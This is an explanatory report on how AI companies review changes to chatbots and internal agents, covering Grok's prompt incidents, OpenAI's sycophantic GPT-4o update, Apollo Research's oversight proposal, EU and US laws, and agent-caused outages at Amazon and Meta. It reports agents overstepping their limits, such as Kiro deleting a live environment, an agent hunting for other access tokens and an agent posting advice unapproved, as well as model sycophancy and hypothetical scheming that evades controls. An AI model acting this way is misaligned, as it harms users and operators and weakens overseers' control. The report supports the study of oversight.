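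The July change is also the least clearly unilateral of the three. xAI did not say that anyone had acted without permission, nor did it say who had approved the code. An engineer may have followed every rule without knowing that the update would revive the old text.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did start publishing prompts, but not all of them. The lines that it blamed in July had never appeared in its GitHub repository, the public store of its prompts. Willison found that staff were copying the prompts there by hand, and he recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. The technology writer John Gruber pointed out that publication had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after May. "Turns out they don't publish all of them," Gruber (2025) wrote.

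xAI kept its promise only in part, but it still disclosed more of its prompts than most of its competitors. It published its corrections to Grok 4's prompts on July 15. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI was still regularly releasing prompts for several Grok products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their frontier systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps, but without the descriptions of the model's tools.

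There are signs that xAI later stopped publishing Grok's prompts. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated page that tracks the repository, listed the last change as six months old. xAI probably changed Grok's instructions during that time. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He didn't mention xAI, and may not count it as a major lab, so this is only weak support.

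Publishing everything would not have prevented July's failure, because the public can only comment on a prompt, not block it. The weekend's instructions were public, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported on them by Tuesday morning, hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. The old lines would also have been visible if xAI had published them automatically, but few people would have been reading them at 11 PM on a Monday.

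Outsiders can't check whether xAI introduced the review it promised, because the company hasn't described one. A review of the prompt file alone would have missed July's change, which was in the surrounding code. If the review did cover that code, somebody approved the update without noticing what it did.

Of these remedies, the monitoring team should have made the most difference. xAI said it noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, but by its own timings the update stayed live until about 3 PM. If staff noticed at 8 AM, they left Grok running for another seven hours. xAI has not said why. Perhaps few of the overnight answers were alarming, or perhaps nobody on duty had the authority to switch off one of the owner's favourite products.

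In February 2026, two anonymous former xAI employees told The Verge that staff were frustrated by the company's neglect of safety. One called safety a dead area at xAI, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site that relayed the story. They spoke after at least 11 engineers and two co-founders had announced that they were leaving. Musk said the departures were part of a reorganisation. The former employees' comments are a reason to want evidence that xAI kept its promises of May 2025, though they don't show that it broke them.

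### How enforced review works

xAI promised that employees would be unable to change the prompt without review. Software companies have a standard way of doing this, and it works equally well for a prompt, a permission or the settings of an agent that changes production systems.

Engineers keep the text in a repository that records every version. One *branch*, or line of versions, supplies the live product. If that branch is *protected*, the server rejects direct changes to it. An engineer who wants to add a sentence must instead submit a proposal, in which colleagues can compare the old text with the new.

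The server won't accept the proposal until a *required second approver* agrees to it. Companies can reserve this role for a particular team, which makes it the stricter form of two-person approval described earlier. The server should also cancel the approval if the author edits the proposal afterwards. Otherwise the author could get a harmless sentence approved and then replace it.

Before or during this review, an automated test can send several hundred ordinary questions to a private copy of the chatbot that uses the new prompt. Even a crude test would probably have caught the May edit, since it only had to reject an answer about South Africa to a question about baseball.

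If the change passes, a *staged rollout* sends it to a small share of users first. If xAI had limited July's update to 1% of Grok's replies for the whole 16 hours, it would have affected about a hundredth as many replies. But a problem is harder to notice when fewer people see it, so somebody has to read a sample of the answers before the share increases.

Companies also need an *emergency override*, because waiting for a second approver can prolong the harm. It lets one authorised person act immediately, records who they are and what they did, alerts their colleagues and requires a review the next day. It is safest when it can only restore an earlier version or switch a feature off, because an engineer who could also use it to write new instructions could bypass the second approver.

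If the company has only a written policy, an engineer can ignore it and the new prompt will still reach users, though the company might discipline the engineer later if it finds out. With a technical block, the server rejects the change whatever the engineer intended.

For this to work, the live chatbot must accept prompts only from the protected branch. If someone can also type a new prompt straight into a control panel, they can bypass the protection. Administrators can usually switch it off, so that should also require a second person. xAI said that someone had "circumvented" its review in May, which means that either no technical block enforced the review policy or the block had a gap.

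| | February edit | May edit | July update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Would have made the employee ask, but reviewers could still miss it | Would have stopped it, if there was no other route to the live prompt | Uncertain, because the old lines may not have appeared in the proposal |
| Automated tests | Only with a question about Musk, Trump and misinformation | Very likely to catch it | Likely, if the tests included replies to hateful posts |
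| Staged rollout | Fewer people affected | Far fewer strange replies | Far fewer hateful replies |

The problem in the uncertain July entry has a fairly simple remedy. When a code change restores old instructions, a reviewer may see a few lines of code and none of the instructions. Software can assemble the complete prompt exactly as the model will receive it, then show the reviewer every sentence that has changed since the day before.

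Technical blocks don't resolve the case where the person who wants a change owns the company. In June 2025, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and he promised to fix it. The *New York Times* later put 41 political questions to Grok, using the prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's summary of the analysis, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reports that by July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Some of the changes came directly after complaints by Musk.

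The order of events doesn't prove that he dictated the wording. But if he did ask for a change, the second approver would have been one of his employees, and the proposal would probably have met every formal requirement and been approved. He may also have been entitled to make the decision, since an owner has the authority to choose a chatbot's political tone but may not have the authority to skip a safety test.

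### The GPT-4o update that reviewers doubted

OpenAI released its update over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update changed the model's behavior through training but gave it no new tools or access, so it added a capability only in a loose sense. It is still useful to compare with Grok because OpenAI has described its review in unusual detail.

The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

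By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce it, and on Monday they began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term user feedback. The second, published on May 2, disclosed that testers had been uneasy before the launch.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

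Before the launch, automated evaluations of the update's skills and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

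OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague feeling, and it chose the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

The situation resembles the hidden profiles in Stasser and Titus's experiments. The testers knew that the tone had changed, the researchers knew why excessive agreement could be harmful, and the training designers knew that they had added a reward for pleasing users. Someone who knew all three facts might have guessed the problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether these people shared what they knew with each other.

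### How much a tester's doubt should count

OpenAI hasn't said how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. Without those figures, it is hard to say how unreasonable the decision was at the time.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would feel uneasy about 35, of which eight would be flawed. An update that made them uneasy would therefore have about a 23% chance of a serious flaw, up from 10% for updates in general. That is too low to justify abandoning the update, but high enough to justify a few more days of testing.

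The A/B test was hardly evidence at all about this particular flaw, though OpenAI treated it as opposing evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy partly as tailoring answers to look better to the people judging them without improving them. A test of whether users like the answers can't detect that, and may even favour the flawed version. If users would have liked both a sycophantic update and a sound one, their approval should not have changed the 23%.

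The number of favourable results mattered less than whether any of the tests could detect the problem the testers suspected. None of OpenAI's tests could, so the testers' impression was the best evidence it had.

### What can now block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would formally treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It had previously used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Someone must now explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.

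OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small ones. It hadn't proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch." That conclusion casts some doubt on approval rules that depend on staff recognising which changes are significant.

These commitments address the right problem, but OpenAI doesn't say who gives the new approval, how strong a tester's doubt has to be to block it, or whether the head of a product team can overrule that doubt. If the same people weigh the same doubts against the same encouraging figures, they could make the same decision again, even if they document it better.

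Giving every tester a veto would block too many good updates, as in the earlier example of five colleagues. Instead, a tester's written doubt could delay the launch until someone runs a test that might confirm the doubt. Anyone who wanted to launch sooner would have to sign a statement explaining why the doubt was wrong and send it to both the tester and the leadership.

Enforced code review would not have stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025. The update went through tests, expert review and a trial with a small group of users, and there is no sign that anyone evaded these checks. Testers said the model seemed "slightly off", but nothing in OpenAI's process required anyone to find out what they meant. Technical blocks can make an engineer wait for a colleague's answer, though xAI's apparently did not in May, but they can't make the person who decides on a release take a colleague's concern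 seriously.

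## 2025–2026: proposals and laws on models used inside the company

Users noticed Grok's new instructions and ChatGPT's flattery because both chatbots were public. When a company gives new access to a model that only its own staff use, customers can't notice problems and complain.

By 2025, companies were relying on models used internally for serious work. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. Kwon and Casper report that in late 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the figure at his company at about 90%. A company may also have a reason never to release its best model, because keeping a model that speeds up work on its successor private preserves the company's lead. Developers still release most of their flagship models, so this is still a prediction.

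Kwon and Casper compare customers' use of a model with its use inside the company. Customers reach a model through an interface that limits and records what they do, while some employees have the wider access described earlier and can also let the model call other AI systems. Customers also want a product that doesn't change unexpectedly, so developers release numbered versions, and each new version is a natural occasion for a review. Inside the company, staff can copy an approved model and adapt the copies for different jobs without a release that would prompt a review.

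Users, journalists, researchers and competitors can discover problems with a public product even if the developer doesn't disclose them, but almost everything outsiders know about an internal model comes from its developer. Kwon and Casper argue that the public still has a stake in internal models because companies use them to build the ones they later release. The same secrecy limits the evidence for their argument. Much of what they and *AI Behind Closed Doors* report about internal use comes from executives' public statements.

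### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. The paper's main concern is *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped build its successor could plant flaws that nobody thought to look for. The paper also warns that a few people with private use of a very capable model could gain enough power to threaten a democratic government. Both dangers are hypothetical, and the paper's proposal covers only the most advanced general-purpose systems.

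Regulators in other industries control dangerous products before they go on sale. An American manufacturer test-marketing a new chemical must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the test is safe and state the maximum number of people the test could expose. An experimental aircraft may make test flights only in a designated area. Apollo proposes similar limits on the use of internal models. But chemical regulators have established tests for toxicity, whereas Apollo concedes in its paper that testing an AI model in advance is an imperfect way to tell whether it is dangerous.

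Under the proposal, a company writes three documents. Its frontier safety framework sets the tests and safeguards a model needs before staff use it, as well as before release. An *internal usage policy* lists which people and other AI systems may use a particular model, and for what purpose. For example, security researchers might get full access and the sales team little or none. An *oversight framework* sets out who enforces the other two documents and what information they can demand.

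Two new bodies carry this out. The Internal Deployment Team, a group of technical and governance staff, tests models and controls access to them. The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board decides whether staff may use a model and on what conditions. The company could appoint independent experts to the Overseeing Board. If a model became important enough to national security, government officials could fill that role instead.

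Take the earlier example of a group that wants to connect an unreleased model to the live internet for five people. Their request would pass between the two bodies like this:

1. The Deployment Team tests the model, with help from outside specialists, for dangerous abilities, scheming and the ability to escape control. It then applies the safeguards that the company's framework requires for those results.
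2. It reports the results and safeguards to the Overseeing Board, and adds a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and the safety work on it.
3. The Overseeing Board asks for more tests if it needs them, then decides. If it agrees, it writes the usage policy, which here might name the five people and the websites the model may visit.
4. The Overseeing Board informs the Deployment Team, which only then switches on the access.
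5. The Overseeing Board tells the staff concerned, and in some cases a government agency, what the model can do and who may use it.
6. The Deployment Team monitors how people use the model. Software can lock out anyone who breaks the policy, and the Overseeing Board can audit permissions, especially after a near miss.

This would prevent the Overseeing Board from being presented with a decision already carried out, because the model gets no access until the board has agreed. The five people could in good faith have opened the connection without asking anyone senior under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, but they could not have done so under Apollo's proposal, as long as nobody outside the Deployment Team has credentials to open it.

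The steps start with a new model, though, and this model may have gone through them months ago. The Overseeing Board could address this by listing the permitted tools and connections in each usage policy, so that anyone who wanted to add one would have to come back for a new policy.

The Overseeing Board would depend heavily on the Deployment Team, which tests the model, applies the safeguards and reports on both. If the report is wrong, all the members may make the same mistake, like the five reviewers in the earlier example who had read one flawed test report. The proposal reduces this risk by letting the Overseeing Board commission outside assessments. The board's independence is harder to secure because the company would appoint its members. The paper acknowledges that an outside board can fail if others can overrule or disband it, and gives OpenAI's former board as an example.

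### Gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined how laws and bills of 2025 treat internal use: the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps in all of them.

One gap is that some internal use may not trigger these rules. The federal bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that used a powerful model only in-house would arguably still have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request, but the ban would give it no reason to comply. California's and New York's laws require companies to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but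 do not define "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A week's trial with five people might not count under any of these readings.

Oversight can also miss changes made between assessments, as in the example of the system that changed substantially between January and March. Under the two state laws, companies report every three months and set their own criteria for which changes they must disclose. The EU's code handles capability grants better, because giving a model more tools can require the developer to update its safety report. But the developer judges whether each change is "material", so the same problem can arise.

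Regulators would still have limited information under these measures. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments, not the underlying test data, and neither state's law sets up an independent way to check the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand much more information, but only from companies they already knew to ask. New York's law partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to register, but registration doesn't reveal which models they use internally.

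Kwon and Casper don't recommend a single remedy. A law could apply whenever a model does work that the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. That would catch many of the riskiest capability grants, but regulators would depend on the company to report each one. Alternatively, a law could apply once a company has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. Regulators could verify this more easily, but the law could cover harmless models that are heavily used and miss a lightly used model that has the production passwords.

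### What the EU rules require

The AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, which the Act defines to include supplying a system "for own use". Kwon and Casper therefore think the Act can cover a system that only the developer's staff use in the EU. On their narrow reading, the Act's exemption for scientific research would cover a model built only for study, such as one trained to misbehave so that researchers can examine it, but not a model that helps engineers build the company's next product.

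It is less certain whether the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, when they are used only inside the company. The Act's scope provision mentions placing these models on the market but not putting them into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text, treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would bring most internal models under the Act, since staff usually connect them to tools and company data. But a recital is a weak basis for a legal duty because recitals are not binding, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes about a different recital that appears to exempt research models. Courts can still use recitals to interpret an unclear article, so a court could decide either way.

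The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers may show that they comply with the EU AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers that sign the chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks and assess those risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, even if they never release the model. The first incident report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The detailed report on a model's abilities and safeguards is due only when the developer places the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the AI Office mainly receives the framework, which describes the company's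 procedures in general terms.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and it can request information, obtain access to a model or order its recall.

### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

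Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework that explains how they review risks and safeguards before extensive internal use, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use (including the risk that a model gets around oversight), and how they make sure staff follow these procedures. Like OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, the law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law also counts serious injuries.

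The company must then comply with its framework. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. This requirement is the part of the law that matters most for skipped reviews, because it makes a company's published promises legally binding. If a framework says that a committee will assess every major new internal agent and a manager launches one without telling the committee, the company may have broken the law. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to breach. The attorney general would have struggled to enforce the wording that OpenAI called ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

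SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The text does not limit the ban to public statements. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to an executive who wrongly told the directors that a review had taken place, because the duty falls on the company.

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

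A skipped review does not by itself count as a critical safety incident. The term covers deaths and injuries caused by tampering with a model's weights or by losing control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's network without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it.

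New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the act's text with a version close to California's law. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws' requirements for frameworks differ slightly, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A regulator could use New York's wording to reject a vague framework.

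New York also gives developers less time to report an incident. They have 72 hours from when they determine that it happened or know enough to reasonably believe it did. A company needs the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

New York's regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the department can write rules to implement the law, a power California's regulator lacks, and this might let it define the term "extensively". DWT also warns that both state laws could be targets of President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

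| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Probably, when staff in the EU use the model as part of a system | Yes, but the review applies only before "extensive" use | Yes, with the same limit |
| What must the developer write? | A risk framework; a detailed model report only on release | A public framework that covers internal use | The same, "in detail" |
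| Regular reports | Framework and updates to the AI Office | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary to the Department of Financial Services every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office within two to 15 days | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
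| Enforcement | Commission can request information, obtain access or order a recall | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

These laws mostly require a company to have rules, follow them and report some of the results. None of them requires the company to ask a regulator before it gives an internal model new access.

### Whistleblowers

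Since regulators see so little, they may learn that someone gave an AI system new capabilities without review only if an employee tells them. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a tester on a safety team, but it may not include a product engineer who sees a colleague bypass a review.

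Covered employees can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but they don't have to be right. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists.

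SB 53 will often protect a covered employee who reports a skipped review. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its published framework, so if the framework required the review, the employee can report the omission without showing that anyone was in danger. If only an unpublished team rule required the review, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that skipping it created a specific danger of catastrophe. Giving internet access to a model that is very good at hacking without a review might meet this test, but giving a coding assistant one more password almost certainly wouldn't.

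California's older, general whistleblower law protects people who report legal violations, and SB 53 states that employees outside the covered group can use it to report breaches of the new rules. The product engineer could therefore report the same skipped review under the older law.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. A channel like this would have been a more reliable way for OpenAI's directors in 2022 to learn about the test in India than a chance meeting in a hallway, though the news might have taken three months to reach them.

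A covered employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order the company to stop the alleged retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

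The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Kwon and Casper point out that even where protection is strong, a report depends on someone who notices the problem, understands its legal significance and is willing to risk their career.

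### Cost, secrecy and slower research

Companies may object that these measures would cost too much. *AI Behind Closed Doors* answers that its safeguards would apply only to models that cross a "tripwire", such as a test result that shows a dangerous ability. It also suggests that governments could offer cooperative companies energy supplies or better security. Kwon and Casper add that developers already take many of the necessary precautions for models they release. But companies would still have to pay for tests before each internal deployment, because they can't otherwise know whether a model has crossed a tripwire.

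Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Apollo proposes that they share details only with selected staff and government agencies, and that outside testers sign confidentiality agreements and work at a secure site if necessary. The public would learn only that the safeguards exist and roughly how they work. Kwon and Casper note that nuclear, banking and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets, though they accept that AI regulators would need secure facilities and specialist staff. These answers deal convincingly with leaks to competitors, but the public would have to rely on regulators who may be relying on summaries.

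The objection that review would slow down safety research is harder to answer. Researchers often need a model without its safeguards, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly designed rules could discourage useful experiments. Apollo's usage policies help by giving vetted researchers wider access than other staff, but an experiment that takes an afternoon could still wait weeks for the Overseeing Board to meet. The board could approve whole classes of experiment in advance, such as any test in a sandbox with no outside connection, and save its meetings for requests that go further.

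Independent members may also know too little about AI to challenge the engineers. Under Apollo's proposal, the Deployment Team supplies technical knowledge, and the Overseeing Board can call in outside experts when it is uncertain. The members would still need to know enough to recognise an incomplete answer. Appointing one or two members who have tested such models would probably help more than occasional outside advice.

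### What to do about an unreviewed grant

Suppose an engineer in California discovers that colleagues have connected an unreleased model to the live internet without a review. The engineer should write down what the model can reach, when the access began, and which rule seems to have required approval. The engineer should then ask whoever has the authority to approve the connection whether they did, because a colleague's assurance may be wrong. At Anthropic this would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group. The engineer can also ask them to close the connection while they investigate, which does little harm if the access turns out to be fine.

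If they don't respond, or are involved, the engineer can use the company's anonymous channel or go to the attorney general. The engineer would be wise to talk to a lawyer before copying any documents, and to check whether the published framework covers the missed review, since that largely determines whether there is a violation to report.

California's attorney general could compare the engineer's account with the framework and the company's latest summary to the Office of Emergency Services, then sue if the company broke its own rules. SB 53 provides for a fine but no order to disconnect the model, so the company could leave the connection open during the case. If the model falls under the AI Act, the European Commission could act more directly by requesting information about the connection and access to the model. Once the RAISE Act is in force, New York's regulator could ask for the company's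 assessment of the risk from internal use. If the company replied that five users were not "extensive" use, the regulator could try to write a rule that live internet access counts, however few people use it.

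## Late 2025 to July 2026: agents given access to company systems

The proposals and laws above assume that somebody decides to give a model access to a company's systems. With the agents that staff now use every day, there may be no separate decision to grant access. An employee gives a coding agent a task, and the agent runs under the employee's own account, able to read, change or delete whatever the employee can. The practice has spread quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of software developers reported using AI agents in 2025, and a smaller survey in which 59% did in April 2026.

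### Inherited permissions

Companies often give engineers more access than their daily work requires. An engineer who maintains a database may have permission to delete it, in case that is ever necessary. The company relies on the engineer to use that permission only when needed, to hesitate before taking an irreversible step and to ask a colleague when unsure. An agent running under the same account has the same permissions but may lack the engineer's caution.

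The engineer's settings then effectively give the agent a new capability. The company approved the engineer's access, and probably the tool, but the engineer alone decided to give the tool that access.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal log of cases in which agents went too far. In one, a user asked Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent that failed to log in began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to overeagerness and says it doesn't currently see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. It doesn't say how often such cases occur.

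A company can separate the agent's powers from the engineer's by giving the agent its own account. Guidance from AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business) puts companies whose staff and agents share some roles, or sets of permissions, at the lowest level of maturity. These companies' logs don't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

An agent's account can also follow *least privilege*, with only the access its job requires. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a service that exchanges a user's access token for a narrower one. The new token works for a particular resource and carries the identities of both the user and the agent. Finally, a company can require approval before an agent does anything destructive or public, such as deleting a live system or publishing a file.

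None of this necessarily involves a second person. If the engineer who wants the agent also creates its account, chooses its permissions and answers its requests, they are still deciding alone.

### Amazon's outages

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had played a part in at least two AWS outages. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Four people familiar with the matter said that in mid-December 2025, engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes to a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's whole environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Employees linked another outage to Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

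Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the December event had affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also told reporters it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted the environment.

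The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. A misconfigured role would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and the newspaper's sources described what Kiro did with that access. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same thing. A person might not have, since deleting a live system is a drastic way to fix a problem, but nobody has published a comparison. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

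They differ more over the other outage. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But an AWS spokesperson referred to safeguards introduced "following these events", in the plural, and Amazon told reporters that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. The incident may have affected only an internal system, but Amazon has not explained the discrepancy.

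Kiro had its access in December because someone had set up a role with "broader permissions than expected", in Amazon's words, and an engineer let Kiro use it. Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so the engineer may have changed that setting or approved the deletion. Amazon hasn't said which, but the engineer could do either alone. According to the *Financial Times*, AWS would normally have required a second person to approve such changes, but the engineers in both incidents didn't need that approval.

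AWS then introduced mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. A second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's, so the remedy is consistent with either explanation, although The Decoder thought it fit poorly with Amazon's claim of user error. The value of the review depends on whether a colleague approves each change or only the engineer's access, which Amazon has not published. A colleague reviewing each change would have a chance to notice that Kiro was about to delete the environment, but if the colleague approved only the access, Kiro could still do so afterwards.

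Giving Kiro its own account, without permission to delete production systems, would probably have prevented the outage even though the engineer's role was misconfigured. AWS advises its customers to create a dedicated role for each type of agent and never to let an agent assume a user's credentials. According to the newspaper, AWS itself had treated the tools as extensions of the people using them. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that in December 2026 AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

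Engineers at Amazon also had a reason to hand work to these tools, because the company reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). Such a target rewards engineers for using a tool whether or not they have limited its access first, though it doesn't require anyone to skip a review.

Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026 about outages on its shopping site. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reported that an internal document first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also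 denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. This denial is consistent with the peer review at AWS, which applies to production access whatever tool an engineer uses.

### Bad advice on Meta's internal forum

An agent without access to a system may still affect it by advising someone who has access. In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours staff could access sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* attributes these details to The Information, a technology news site.

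Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said nobody had misused user data and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Meta also told The Verge that the employee interacting with the system was "fully aware", according to a partial quotation by the identity-verification company Sumsub (2026). Meta's defence is, in effect, that the colleague should have checked the answer.

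It is reasonable to expect that of an engineer who is about to change who can see user data, but people often check the wrong thing. In an experiment with 36 participants, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people overseeing an agent ran tests and inspected its output, yet never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident when they missed defects as when they found them. Meta's second employee may have checked the advice the same way and found nothing wrong.

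The first access that mattered was the agent's ability to post. It is not clear from the reports who gave it that ability or whether the engineer knew about it. If the agent used the engineer's forum account, it had a permission that seems harmless for a person to have, because people normally read what they have written before they post it. The simplest control would be to have the agent write a draft and the engineer post it, which would add a check by the engineer but not by a second person.

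The second employee could then expose the data to more staff without anyone else's approval. A rule requiring the team responsible for sensitive data to approve any such change would have involved someone else. It would also have worked if the bad advice had come from a colleague or an old wiki page. But urgent repairs would sometimes have to wait.

### OpenAI's long-running model

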